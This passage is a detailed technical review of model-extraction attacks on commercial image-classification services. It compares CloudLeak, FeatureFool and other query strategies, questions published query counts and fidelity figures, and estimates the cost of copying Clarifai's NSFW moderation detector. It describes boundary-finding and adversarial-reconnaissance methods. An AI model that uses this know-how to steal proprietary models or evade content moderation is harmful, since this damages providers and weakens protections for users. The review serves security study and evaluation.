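T = max( (10 − z) − z + M, 0 ) = max( 10 − 2z + M, 0 )

The triplet loss reaches zero at z = 5 + M/2, which is 5 (the halfway point) for M = 0, 6 for M = 2 and 9 for M = 8. The search should stop there, because going further would change more pixels without lowering the loss. A small margin M leaves the picture near the middle, where the substitute's confidence is likely to be low, while a large one moves it well into the guide's class. This is what Yu and colleagues mean by saying that M controls the confidence score, though the control is only approximate because the substitute's boundary may not lie halfway between the two pictures.

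They set M to 0.5 minus the average feature distance between pictures in the source's class. If that average is greater than 0.5, M is negative, and the triplet loss reaches zero before the halfway point. In a later test on evading a detector of suspicious queries, they instead set M to a fraction of the feature distance between the original and the altered picture. They also preferred the smallest λ that worked and kept the triplet loss above zero, so the finished pictures stop a little short of the margin.

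The method first computes the source's features, then a salience map showing which of them matter most for the class and should change. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, then searches for the smallest change to the pixels that produces those feature changes.

FeatureFool does not seem essential to the attack. At the largest budgets, the Carlini-Wagner method did slightly better on two of the four models that Yu and colleagues studied most closely. They also acknowledge that FeatureFool can change pictures too much. Training on many heavily distorted flowers makes the copy less accurate.

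### Do boundary points fix the model?

Yu and colleagues justify their method with a geometric argument. Suppose the victim and the substitute are both linear classifiers with two classes and p inputs. The boundary between the classes is then a hyperplane (a line when p is 2, a plane when p is 3). An attacker who has enough points exactly on the victim's boundary can use them to determine it. Random points don't determine the boundary in this way, so the attacker would need many more of them.

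With p features, p points on a linear boundary are enough to determine it if they are in general position, which rules out special cases such as three points in a row when p is 3. For example, if a moderation model uses two features and flags a picture when x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 4, the points (4, 0) and (0, 2) lie on its boundary, and only one line passes through both. Two ordinary points are not enough. The model passes (1, 1) as harmless and flags (3, 2), but countless lines separate those points, including x₁ + x₂ = 3, which is not the model's boundary.

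But the attacker first has to know that a point is on the boundary, and a label shows only which side the point is on. A score of exactly 0.5 would reveal a boundary point, but when the service returns exact scores, boundary points have almost no advantage, because the algebra that Tramèr and colleagues used works just as well with p + 1 random points. In the two-feature example, using two boundary points instead of three random ones would save one query. Boundary points also show only where the line is, not how quickly the score changes on either side of it, so the copy would have the right labels but possibly the wrong confidence scores.

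When the service returns only labels, choosing points saves many queries because the attacker can base each choice on the previous answers, which is not the reason given in the argument. The attacker can draw a line from a harmless point to an offensive one and keep halving the gap, as with the skin-colour filter. Finding one boundary point to within a thousandth of the line's length takes ten queries, so finding two takes 20, compared with on the order of 2,000 for random points.

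CloudLeak has a further problem because its pictures lie near the substitute's boundary, not the victim's. Suppose the substitute's boundary is the wrong line from above, x₁ + x₂ = 3, and the attacker sends two points on it, (3, 0) and (0, 3). The victim scores the first as 3, which is harmless, and the second as 6, which is offensive. Neither is on the victim's boundary, so an attacker who treated them as boundary points would only recover the substitute's line.

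The answers are still useful because they show that the true line crosses the x₁ axis beyond 3 and the x₂ axis below 3. The actual crossings are at 4 and 2. The substitute gave both points a score of 0.5, so any answer would have moved its line. This is the usual argument for active learning, and it supports the method better than the hyperplane argument does. The two boundaries should get closer as training continues, but in the first round the substitute's output layer is untrained, so its boundary could be almost anywhere.

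The argument also doesn't fit the number of queries. Fixing even one flat boundary in the pixel space of a 224-by-224 colour picture would take 150,528 points. The argument is more plausible if the inputs are the features from the frozen layers, but it still fails for Clarifai's NSFW detector. To copy it, Yu and colleagues used ResNet50, which passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and sent at most 1,500 queries, too few to fix even a flat boundary in those features.

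Deep networks are not linear. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a circle, but no fixed number of points determines a curve that can bend freely. Frozen features help because classes that are tangled together in pixel space can often be separated by a fairly flat boundary in feature space. But the victim computes its own features, so a boundary that is flat in those features may be curved in the substitute's.

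The case for near-boundary pictures rests on experiments. On the four models Yu and colleagues studied most closely, copies trained on FeatureFool's pictures were 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate, at the largest budgets, than copies trained on the same number of random pictures. This advantage is real but much smaller than one might expect from the geometry.

### Other ways of choosing the queries

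*DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on tracing stolen models, groups query strategies by where the pictures come from. Attackers may alter a small seed set of relevant pictures, draw on large public collections, or generate all their pictures artificially. Most strategies from before or around the time of CloudLeak belong to the first two groups.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started from a seed set. They trained a reader of handwritten digits on MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and attacked it using only its labels. Queries made of random noise taught their substitutes nothing. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the victim label them and trained a first substitute. From each picture x they made a new one:

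x_new = x + 0.1 · sign(J(x))

Here J(x) lists, for each pixel, how much the substitute's score for the picture's label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The formula changes every pixel's brightness by 0.1 in whichever direction raises that score. The attackers sent the new pictures to the victim, retrained the substitute, and repeated the process. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 pictures into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400.

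The resulting copy was 67.00 percent accurate, and another that started from 150 standard test digits reached 81.20 percent. That was enough for Papernot and colleagues, who wanted to make adversarial examples that would also fool the original. Up to 84.24 percent of those made with the better copy did. Their formula tends to move a picture deeper into its current class, which is the opposite of what FeatureFool does. They later found that switching between positive and negative steps improved the copy. They also proposed altering only a random sample of the pictures in later rounds, so that the number of queries would stop doubling.

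Correia-Silva and colleagues used no rule to select their queries. Their 65,660 face pictures are consistent with 980 photographs, each sent as the original and in 66 altered versions. The alterations, such as cropping, blurring and rotation, were not chosen to bring the pictures near the decision boundary. An attacker could avoid most of these queries by having the service label only the originals and making the altered versions afterwards, assuming that a blurred happy face is still happy. The copy would then miss any cases where blurring changes the service's label.

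ActiveThief (Pal and colleagues, 2020) uses active learning to choose its queries from a public collection of images. In the same team's earlier paper, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the copies agreed closely with their victims after using 10 to 30 percent of the available pictures. Unlike CloudLeak, this approach sends real photographs with no artificial distortion, though they may have little to do with the victim's subject.

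A year later, in *INVERSENET*, Gong, Chen and colleagues succeeded with pictures far from the decision boundary. They begin with a few random public pictures and repeatedly add the one least like any already chosen, so that the first batch is varied. They train a substitute on the victim's answers and measure how much noise it takes to change the substitute's label for each remaining picture. They then send the victim the pictures that need the most noise. They also use the victim's answers to train a second network to reconstruct typical examples of each class, and send those as further queries.

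With equal query budgets, Gong and colleagues' method produced closer copies than ActiveThief or the method of Papernot and colleagues on digits, traffic signs and small photographs of objects. They did not compare it with CloudLeak, so the result does not show which of those two is better. It is still evidence against the idea that only pictures near the boundaries between classes are worth paying for. Training on typical pictures teaches the copy what each class looks like, which it has to learn as well as the exact boundaries.

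### Why the published query counts are not like for like

Yu and colleagues include a table that makes their attack look dramatically cheaper than earlier ones. It lists about 3,000 queries for their own method and between 7,000 and 111,000 for four others, the highest being an attack by Juuti and colleagues. ActiveThief is not in the table. Set beside what each attack was trying to do, the counts look like this:

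| Attack | Queries listed | Victim | Answers used | Starting point of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | about 102,000 | Small models, such as logistic regressions | Mostly scores | Untrained model |
| Papernot and colleagues | about 7,000 | Digit reader | Labels | Untrained network |
| Correia-Silva and colleagues | about 66,000 | Emotion detector | Labels | Face-recognition network |
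| Yu and colleagues | about 3,000 | Signs, flowers, faces, emotions, NSFW | Scores | Networks trained on photographs or faces |

The figure of 102,000 is hard to reconcile with the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on live services, which took between 650 and 4,013 queries. The figure of 7,000 is consistent with the attack on the digit reader, whose pictures have only 784 pixels. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign model of their own, starting with 1,000 pictures. Doubling that number six times would give 64,000 queries, for a copy with 71.42 percent accuracy. The traffic-sign model is more like CloudLeak's victims than the digit reader is, and using 64,000 queries for the comparison would make the gap much wider than it appears in the table.

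The comparison with Correia-Silva and colleagues errs in the other direction, by overstating the cost of their attack. The table lists their attack as using 66,000 queries at a high cost, but that run cost $6.57. The expensive run used 3.4 million unrelated pictures and cost $342.07. Yu and colleagues call their own costs low, although they paid $7.65 to copy the flower model.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks are comparable only when the attackers start with the same knowledge. They sort attacks by how closely the attacker's pictures match the victim's training data, how detailed the victim's answers are, and whether the copy has the same architecture as the victim. That gives 24 combinations, none of which covers more than 11 of the 47 papers they reviewed. They also distinguish a query budget from the number of queries an attack needs, because researchers who allow themselves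 66,000 queries may have had a good copy long before the last one.

Yu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rerunning three of the older strategies against the same commercial models, with the substitute's architecture held fixed. On the flower model, the method of Papernot and colleagues reached 81.76 percent accuracy with 2,550 queries, and Yu and colleagues' own method, FeatureFool, matched it with about 2,000. The unselective approach of Correia-Silva and colleagues reached 78.92 percent with 3,000 queries, while FeatureFool reached 88.14 percent with 2,550. FeatureFool did better in both cases, but by far less than the 22-fold difference between 66,000 and 3,000 queries. Most of the difference in the table disappears once every strategy has a good pretrained network and relevant pictures.

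*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) raises a similar doubt about the whole field. If a few well-chosen queries could copy a complex model, the same methods should let researchers train models with very few human labels. Yet work on active learning generally reports smaller savings than work on model extraction. The paper attributes most of the apparent success of extraction to the data that attackers already have. The flower experiment fits that explanation fairly well. With 2,550 unaltered flower pictures and no selection, Yu and colleagues made a copy that was 79.22 percent accurate, compared with 90.69 percent for the victim model.

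## How closely have live services been copied?

Yu and colleagues copied live services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM and Google, using between 2,000 and 3,320 queries for each. The copies came within one to three percentage points of their victims' accuracy, and a copy of Clarifai's moderation detector was similarly close. The table gives the accuracy of each victim, the copy trained on pictures altered with FeatureFool, and a copy trained on the same number of unaltered pictures.

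| Service and task | Queries | Victim | Copy, altered pictures | Copy, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 43 traffic signs | 2,150 | 77.93% | 76.05% | 70.03% |
| Microsoft, 102 flowers | 2,550 | 90.69% | 88.14% | 79.22% |
| Face++, 7 emotions | 2,000 | 72.10% | 70.76% | 58.10% |
| IBM, 83 faces | 3,320 | 84.94% | 83.73% | not given |
| Google, 102 flowers | 2,550 | 89.22% | 88.14% | 60.10% |

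The IBM victim model was trained to recognise 83 people from 12,502 photographs, and its test set had ten pictures of each person. The two flower victim models shared a training collection and a test set of 1,020 pictures. For Face++, Yu and colleagues took their queries from KDEF, a research collection of 4,900 photographs showing 70 people acting out seven expressions from five angles.

The copies were poor at first but improved quickly. The traffic-sign copy was 15.96 percent accurate after 430 queries and 66.91 percent accurate after 1,290. At that middle stage, altered pictures gave an advantage of about 22 percentage points over unaltered ones, for both traffic signs and emotions. By the end, the advantage had shrunk to 6 points for signs and 13 for emotions, though it held at 8 to 9 for flowers. An attacker who can afford more queries may therefore get much of the same result with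 unaltered pictures. The choice of method still matters a good deal. When Yu and colleagues tried the line search of Tramèr and colleagues on the traffic-sign model, 5,000 queries gave a copy that was only 25.17 percent accurate.

### How much weight the CloudLeak numbers can bear

All of these figures are for accuracy. Yu and colleagues also express each one as a share of the victim's accuracy, so that 88.14 percent against 90.69 becomes "97.19×". This looks like fidelity but is not. If the victim is right on a percent of the test pictures and the copy on b percent, with a the larger, then:

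a + b − 100 ≤ fidelity ≤ 100 − (a − b)

Fidelity could be anywhere from 79 to 97 percent for the Microsoft flower copy, 54 to 98 percent for traffic signs and 43 to 99 percent for emotions. The lower limit is the smallest possible share of pictures that both models get right. The upper limit excludes the pictures that the victim gets right and the less accurate copy must get wrong. The true values are probably well above the lower limits, since models tend to get the same pictures right, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to calculate them.

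The gap of a point or two in accuracy between the victim model and its copy also depends on very few pictures. On IBM, the victim got 705 of the 830 test faces right, and the copy got 695. On Google, the difference was 11 flowers out of 1,020. Yu and colleagues give no error bars, but with 830 test pictures, the sampling error on each IBM figure is about 2.5 percentage points either way.

Yu and colleagues also had correctly labelled pictures, which a stranger might lack, and they seem to have used the labels to pick equal numbers from each class. On the custom services, each query budget in the table above is an exact multiple of the number of classes: 50 pictures for each of 43 signs, 25 for each of 102 flowers and 40 for each of 83 faces. Someone with unsorted flower photographs would have many daisies and few of the rarer species.

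It is odd that the copy trained on unaltered pictures was 19 points less accurate in the Google test than in the Microsoft test. Both tests used the same flowers, type of substitute and number of queries, and the FeatureFool copies had the same accuracy to the second decimal place. If Google's answers had been less informative, the FeatureFool copy should have been less accurate too. The 28-point gain from altered pictures on Google is therefore weak evidence for the method until someone explains the low baseline.

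Several numbers in the paper conflict:

- The text gives the Microsoft flower victim an accuracy of 92.01 percent, while the results table has 90.69. The table is more likely to be right. A score of 925 out of 1,020 makes 90.69 percent, but no whole number of pictures makes 92.01.
- The traffic-sign copy has an accuracy of 76.05 percent in the main results and 74.25 percent in the comparison with older attacks, with the same design and number of queries.
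- The listed costs imply that Microsoft charged $1 per 1,000 queries for traffic signs and $3 for flowers, although both models ran on Custom Vision. At the higher rate, the traffic-sign copy would have cost $6.45 instead of $2.15.

The copies were cheap at either rate and close to the victim models by either set of figures. But one experiment is reported with two results that far apart, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

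### A second attack on the flower model

*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes another attack on Microsoft Custom Vision with the same flower collection. This time the victim model was 86.34 percent accurate. The attackers sent general photographs from ImageNet instead of flowers, and they seem to have trained their copies from scratch. Across the four methods they compared, the copies were between 58 and 62 percent accurate with 10,000 photographs, and between 73 and 79 percent accurate with 30,000.

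The researchers' own method did best of the four, at 79.41 percent. It sends each photograph many times with small regions changed, to learn how each region affects the scores. In their offline tests it needed about 13 queries per photograph, so 30,000 photographs would need roughly 400,000 queries.

Yu and colleagues had reached almost the same accuracy, 79.22 percent, with 2,550 unaltered flower pictures and a pretrained network. The two victims were different models, so the comparison is rough. Still, starting with the right kind of pictures and a pretrained network seems to have helped more than having twelve times as many photographs.

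### Emotion detectors, with fidelity measured

In the broadest later test, *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and Pang measured fidelity directly. They presented the work at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference, in July 2024. They copied the emotion detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ using four public collections of faces. They used 80 percent of the pictures in each collection as queries and kept the rest for testing. In the basic attack, they neither selected nor altered the pictures, and they trained the substitute from scratch. The table gives the fidelity of the copies.

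| Face collection | Queries | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF, posed expressions | similar to FER+ | 77.78% | 73.61% | not tested |
| RAF-DB, varied faces from the internet | about 12,000 | 63.53% | 66.76% | 84.35% |
| ExpW, people at social events | about 27,000 | 71.09% | 68.40% | 83.94% |
| FER+, small black-and-white faces | about 3,000 | 63.20% | 64.29% | 80.36% |

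These copies match the originals less closely than one might expect from the CloudLeak figures. On RAF-DB, the copy of Amazon's detector disagreed with the original on more than a third of the faces. Fidelity was higher on KDEF, but that test is easy because the actors exaggerate their expressions, and a random split of photographs of 70 people puts pictures of the same person in both the queries and the test. Fidelity usually fell when Liang and colleagues tested a copy on a different collection from the one they had used for the queries.

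Microsoft had withdrawn its emotion detector over concerns about misuse, so Liang and colleagues could not send it new pictures in 2023. They seem to have used answers from the detector that other researchers had recorded between 2020 and 2022 in HAPI, a public archive. HAPI keeps only the top label and its score, so the team divided the remaining probability equally among the other labels. If the top score was 0.70, for example, each of the six other emotions got 0.05.

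The closest copies came from the service with the least detailed answers. Liang and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the differences between companies, which include training data, how pictures and scores are processed, and Amazon's use of eight emotion labels where the others use seven. How often each service gives its most common answer would also matter. If a detector calls most faces neutral, a copy that has learned little more than to answer "neutral" will agree with it most of the time.

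Fidelity and accuracy also diverged for Amazon's detector, whose copy had its highest fidelity and its lowest accuracy on the same collection, KDEF. The copy had learned to reproduce Amazon's labels for those faces, and these often differed from the expressions the actors were supposed to show.

It is unclear whether Liang and colleagues or Yu and colleagues copied Face++ more closely, although both studies used KDEF. Liang and colleagues report 74 percent fidelity and 66 percent accuracy for their own copy, and 81 percent fidelity and 58 percent accuracy for Yu and colleagues' CloudLeak. But the 81 percent is the CloudLeak copy's accuracy divided by that of Face++. Both CloudLeak figures also come from a copy trained on unaltered pictures, while Yu and colleagues' best copies of Face++ were about 71 percent accurate. The two studies also used different test pictures.

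### What more queries bought

Liang and colleagues also measured how fidelity grew with the number of queries. For Microsoft's detector on RAF-DB, the results were:

| Queries | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 68.94% | 73.80% | 77.36% | 79.43% | 81.42% | 83.29% | 84.35% |

The first 256 queries produced most of the copy's fidelity. Doubling to 512 queries added 4.9 percentage points, doubling again to 1,024 added 3.6, and later doublings added about 2 each. Going from 2,048 queries to 12,224, a sixfold increase, raised fidelity by less than 5 points. If each further doubling added 2 points, 90 percent fidelity would take roughly 100,000 queries, but the curve could just as well flatten before then.

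Some changes improve the copy without more queries. Yu and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, fidelity on RAF-DB rose from 56 to 64 percent for Amazon and from 81 to 84 percent for Microsoft. The gain for Amazon is about as large as the one Yu and colleagues got from altering their flower pictures.

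The design of the substitute made less difference. AlexNet did clearly worst, as it had in CloudLeak, but the other designs performed similarly. Making a ResNet deeper or wider changed fidelity by less than 0.6 points on Amazon and 0.2 on Face++. Pretraining the substitute on photographs or faces helped only slightly, whereas in CloudLeak the pretrained network was essential. The number of queries may explain this difference, since a network can learn useful features from scratch with thousands of labelled faces, but probably not with 500.

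### Did altered pictures help?

In every test that Yu and colleagues reported with an unaltered baseline, altered pictures gave a more accurate copy. This was true of all four methods of alteration. Liang and colleagues tried two of the same methods, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner, on Amazon and Face++, and got mixed results. Fidelity after 2,048 queries was:

| Service and collection | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
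|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, RAF-DB | 45.94% | 42.92% | 46.91% |
| Amazon, FER+ | 44.56% | 49.35% | 50.29% |
| Face++, RAF-DB | 47.91% | 45.28% | 45.48% |
| Face++, FER+ | 67.79% | 47.51% | 47.51% |

They ran the same comparison at 512 and 1,024 queries, for 24 comparisons in all. Altered pictures gave higher fidelity in seven, lower in 16 and the same in one. Six of the seven gains were for Amazon on FER+, where Carlini-Wagner added 5.6 points on average and projected gradient descent 3.4. Mixing altered and unaltered pictures in various proportions produced no clear pattern.

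One possible explanation is that Yu and colleagues started with a pretrained substitute, and Liang and colleagues apparently with an untrained one. An untrained network's early decision boundaries are close to arbitrary, so a picture that confuses it may be no more informative about the victim than any other. But this can't be the full explanation, because Liang and colleagues' altered pictures raised fidelity by 2 to 5 points at every budget in an offline test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, apparently with untrained substitutes too.

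The settings may also have mattered. Yu and colleagues valued the Carlini-Wagner method because its confidence setting could produce pictures near the boundary. Liang and colleagues chose a high setting, which pushes pictures well past the boundary if the search succeeds. Their experiment was therefore a poor test of the idea that the most useful training pictures are those the classifier is uncertain about. They also did not try FeatureFool, and this experiment left out KDEF, the face collection that Yu and colleagues had used.

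The difference in metrics is a less convincing explanation. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy and Liang and colleagues measured fidelity, and a method could in principle improve one without the other. But a copy learns only from the victim's answers, so it would be surprising if it regularly got much better at the task while getting worse at imitating a reasonably accurate victim. The different test pictures could matter more, since posed studio faces are much easier to classify than faces from the internet.

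The later experiment also has problems, including unusually low baselines. Elsewhere in the same paper, 2,048 unaltered pictures gave 57.07 percent fidelity for Amazon on RAF-DB and 59.66 percent on FER+, 11 and 15 points higher than in the table above. Even the best copy from altered FER+ pictures, at 50.29 percent, is well below that 59.66 percent. The Face++ results on FER+ are even stranger, because the copy from unaltered pictures has 67.79 percent fidelity after both 512 and 2,048 queries but only 64.29 percent when Liang and colleagues used the whole collection. The large losses in that row probably shouldn't count for much.

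Other techniques for saving queries also helped less on commercial services than offline. Liang and colleagues tried an active learning method from ActiveThief that picks pictures unlike one another. It raised fidelity by 3 to 10 points on CIFAR-10, but with Microsoft's answers it changed fidelity by less than 1 point for RAF-DB and lowered it at every budget for ExpW. They also tried semi-supervised learning, in which the attacker also trains on pictures the service has not labelled. With 1,024 queries, this raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 49 to 79 percent, but the average gain on the commercial services was about 1 point for Microsoft and 6 for Amazon.

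*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why confusing pictures are an unreliable aid to copying. The experiment trained a generator to make artificial pictures and rewarded it for pictures that left the substitute model uncertain between many classes, for varied pictures, or for both. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 23.1 percent accuracy with the reward for confusion alone and 40.8 percent with the reward for variety alone, so variety accounted for most of the benefit. Adding the confusion reward to the variety reward lowered accuracy to 38.8 percent, but raised it from 41.9 to 43.8 percent when training also included flipped and rotated versions of some pictures.

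Yu and colleagues gave variety as one reason for altering pictures. Their attack started from a balanced set of relevant pictures, which may be why the alterations helped so consistently. An attacker with a pretrained network and good pictures has some reason to expect that altering them will help. For an attacker without those, the results on Amazon and Face++ suggest that sending ordinary pictures is at least as safe.

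### Is a copy a good stand-in for the original?

An attacker who wants a copy for reconnaissance needs it to react to altered pictures as the original does. Liang and colleagues measured this, which they call adversarial fidelity, by making adversarial examples against the copy and counting how often the original gave them the same label as the copy did.

Copies of Amazon's detector agreed with the original on about 16 to 23 percent of altered faces, whatever the image collection, number of queries or training method. Guessing among eight equally common labels would give 12.5 percent. In the same experiments, the copies agreed with the original on 35 to 64 percent of ordinary faces, so a copy that is moderately good on normal pictures can be almost useless for predicting how the original labels altered ones.

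More queries barely improved adversarial fidelity. On RAF-DB, going from 1,024 to 12,224 queries raised ordinary fidelity from 54 to 64 percent but adversarial fidelity only from 21.6 to 22.8 percent. This is a problem for an attacker who hopes to improve a poor stand-in by buying more ordinary answers. Semi-supervised learning made adversarial fidelity slightly worse. Liang and colleagues say that training on altered pictures consistently improved adversarial fidelity, but their table shows an increase in only 17 of 24 comparisons, and most of those increases were small.

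Low agreement does not mean that the original is safe, because adversarial fidelity counts two different outcomes as disagreement. The original may give the correct label, in which case the alteration has failed, or it may give a different wrong label from the copy's, which is enough for an attacker who only needs the original to make some mistake. In Pei and colleagues' offline tests on CIFAR-10, with the same copy, up to 79 percent of altered pictures caused the original to make some mistake, but at most 32 percent caused the particular mistake that the attacker wanted.

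This also explains part of the contrast with Papernot and colleagues, whose better copy yielded adversarial examples that mostly fooled a live digit reader. They counted any mistake as a success, and digits are a much simpler task than emotions. Larger alterations to the pictures also generally fool more models. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers on copying image classifiers that reported success rates for adversarial examples, with maximum alterations ranging from 0.01 to 0.9, so they concluded that these rates can't be used to compare attacks.

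The Amazon result does not carry over directly to a moderation endpoint. A detector that only separates safe pictures from unsafe ones has two possible answers, so a copy would agree with it far more often by chance. It can also make only one kind of mistake on any given picture, so making any mistake is the same as making a particular one. The emotion tests do show that ordinary fidelity, even when measured, is not enough to judge how useful a copy would be for reconnaissance.

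### Did the services become harder to copy?

Yu and colleagues told the five companies about their attack in December 2019 and January 2020. By the time they published, only Face++ had replied, and it encouraged them to try the method on more of its services. To see whether providers had since added protection, Liang and colleagues used HAPI, a dataset of about 1.76 million answers from commercial services. HAPI has answers to the same pictures from 2020, 2021 and 2022, so they could train a separate copy on each year's answers and compare the copies' fidelity.

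If a provider had started to distort its answers to hinder copying, fidelity should have fallen. For Microsoft's emotion detector it rose slightly:

| Collection | Labels unchanged, 2020 to 2021 | Change in fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| FER+ | 96.07% | +5.93 points |
| RAF-DB | 99.76% | +1.10 points |
| ExpW | 99.44% | +0.38 points |

Microsoft's detector also became 3 points more accurate on FER+ over that year. Liang and colleagues think Microsoft updated the model, perhaps with new training data, and that the new version happened to suit those pictures better. Google changed about 9 percent of its labels on ExpW between 2020 and 2021, and the fidelity of a copy fell by 0.47 points. In all the other emotion tests, more than 99 percent of the labels stayed the same and fidelity hardly changed.

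Liang and colleagues found no clear trend and could not conclude whether the companies had strengthened their defences, though they lean towards thinking that most had not. Their evidence supports this view for defences that change the service's answers. Google did return verbal likelihoods such as "possible" and "very likely" instead of exact scores, but when Liang and colleagues made the scores from Amazon and Face++ similarly coarse, the copies got only slightly worse or did not change consistently.

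A provider might also use other kinds of protection, such as watching for suspicious patterns of queries, or slowing down or blocking new accounts. None of these would change the answers that HAPI recorded, so they cannot be detected from its archive. The archive also stops in 2022, so it gives no evidence about what Amazon or Google does today.

### Tests since 2025

Few tests of production vision services were published in 2025 and 2026. The most recent with a clear result is by Pei and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in December 2024 and at a conference in 2025. They trained a Microsoft Custom Vision model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and copied it using only the labels it returned. All their queries were artificial images from a generator. With 20,000 queries, their copy was about as accurate as one made by an earlier method with 100,000.

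The attacker in this test needed no photographs, scores or pretrained network, so the setting was harder than CloudLeak's. But handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify. The same method did much worse in offline tests on natural photographs, where its copies reached 43.86 percent accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 after 30,000 queries and 22.32 percent on a 100-class version after 200,000. Some live services would also reject the method's queries. Liang and colleagues note that commercial services reject pictures of random noise, which rules out attacks that begin with them.

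Live tests are scarce for several practical reasons. Oliynyk and colleagues note that copying a company's model may damage its intellectual property even when the purpose is research, that providers limit queries, and that the hidden model can change during the experiment. Researchers may also have no way to measure accuracy on the task the provider trained the model for. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing on live services, because real attacks would happen there. As examples they cite only three earlier studies, by Correia-Silva and colleagues, Gong and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, the latest from 2021.

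Much of the research on the security of AI services has moved to language models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of attacks, defences and measurements for language-model services. Researchers in this area often test attacks on production services, including some attacks that extract parts of a model, but they test defences on them less than half as often.

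## What did it cost to copy a moderation endpoint, and what would it cost now?

Yu and colleagues spent $1.80 to copy Clarifai's detector of not-safe-for-work (NSFW) pictures, using 1,500 queries at $1.20 per 1,000. The copy labelled 91.60 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 92.10 percent for Clarifai's model. This gap was smaller than for any other service they attacked. The attack was cheap, but it is less clear how closely the copy behaved like the original and how much of its accuracy came from Clarifai's answers.

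### The Clarifai experiment

Clarifai's detector was a fixed model that returned a confidence score for each of two labels, NSFW and safe for work (SFW). Users generally treated a picture as NSFW if its NSFW score was above 0.85. Yu and colleagues collected 1,500 pictures from GitHub, half NSFW and half SFW, to use as queries. Their substitute was a ResNet50, a 50-layer network already trained on ordinary photographs. They tested both models on 1,000 different pictures, also evenly split.

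They repeated the attack with unaltered pictures and with pictures altered by each of four methods, including their own, FeatureFool, which makes pictures that the substitute classifies with low confidence. The table gives the accuracy of each copy.

| Pictures sent | 500 queries ($0.60) | 1,000 queries ($1.20) | 1,500 queries ($1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.10% | 72.30% | 76.10% |
| Projected gradient descent | 66.20% | 74.90% | 78.50% |
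| Feature adversary | 66.20% | 75.00% | 80.20% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.50% | 85.10% | 89.70% |
| FeatureFool | 76.20% | 87.10% | 91.60% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on this test. With FeatureFool, the first 60 cents of queries raised the score to 26 points above guessing, the next 60 cents added 11 points, and the last 60 cents added 4.5.

The method used to alter the pictures made a large difference. At 1,500 queries, projected gradient descent improved on unaltered pictures by only 2.4 points, while FeatureFool improved on them by 15.5. Yu and colleagues attribute the better results of FeatureFool and Carlini-Wagner to the fact that both let the attacker control the confidence of the wrong answer.

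The 76.10 percent accuracy with unaltered pictures is surprisingly low, though. The same kind of substitute told 102 species of flower apart with 79.22 percent accuracy after training on 25 unaltered pictures of each, and here it had about 750 for each of only two labels. NSFW pictures vary far more than pictures of one species, which may explain some of this. The training settings may also have suited altered pictures better. If so, the 15.5-point gain overstates how much FeatureFool helps.

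Some of the published numbers also conflict. The paper's text gives 76.10 percent for unaltered pictures at 1,000 queries, but its table gives 72.30. The table is probably right, because the same figure appears twice in a row in the text. Two of the Carlini-Wagner results don't match the percentages printed beside them, which imply accuracies of about 73.5 and 86.2 percent instead of 71.50 and 85.10. Neither problem affects the result for FeatureFool at 1,500 queries.

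### What a gap of half a point shows

Clarifai's model got 921 of the 1,000 test pictures right, and the copy got 916. The standard error measures how much such a result typically varies from one random set of test pictures to another. For a model with accuracy p on N pictures, it is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N ) = √( 0.921 × 0.079 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0085

That is about 0.9 percentage points for each model, more than the whole gap between them.

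Both models were tested on the same pictures, so only the pictures that one got right and the other got wrong help to rank them. There must be at least five of these. If there were exactly five, all of them favoured Clarifai, but two equally accurate models would still have a one in 16 chance of all five favouring the same model. If there were more, some favoured the copy, and the gap is even more likely to arise by chance. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the copy was less accurate than the original, but it does not show that they were equally accurate either. If the two models often disagreed, the true gap could be two or three points.

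How often they disagreed is the more important unknown. Clarifai's model made 79 mistakes and the copy made 84. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong label, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If k is the number of pictures that both got wrong, then:

disagreements = (79 − k) + (84 − k) = 163 − 2k

Since k can be anything from 0 to 79, the two models disagree on between 5 and 163 of the 1,000 pictures, which puts fidelity between 83.7 and 99.5 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 1,000 × 0.079 × 0.084 ≈ 7 mistakes and disagree on about 149 pictures, for a fidelity of about 85 percent. A real copy should have higher fidelity than that because it learned from its victim.

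Yu and colleagues could have settled this at no extra cost. They had to send all 1,000 test pictures to Clarifai to measure its accuracy, so they had both models' labels for every picture and only needed to count the differences. They say altered pictures improved what they call test agreement, but they publish only accuracy.

Similar accuracy alone is weak evidence of copying, since companies that build their models separately can end up with similar scores. Imagga's *Adult Content Detection Model* reports an accuracy of 92.45 percent for the company's own detector. This is a vendor's test of its own product, with three categories and different pictures, so it can't be compared directly with the Clarifai result, but it shows that a detector can score about 92 percent without being a copy of Clarifai's.

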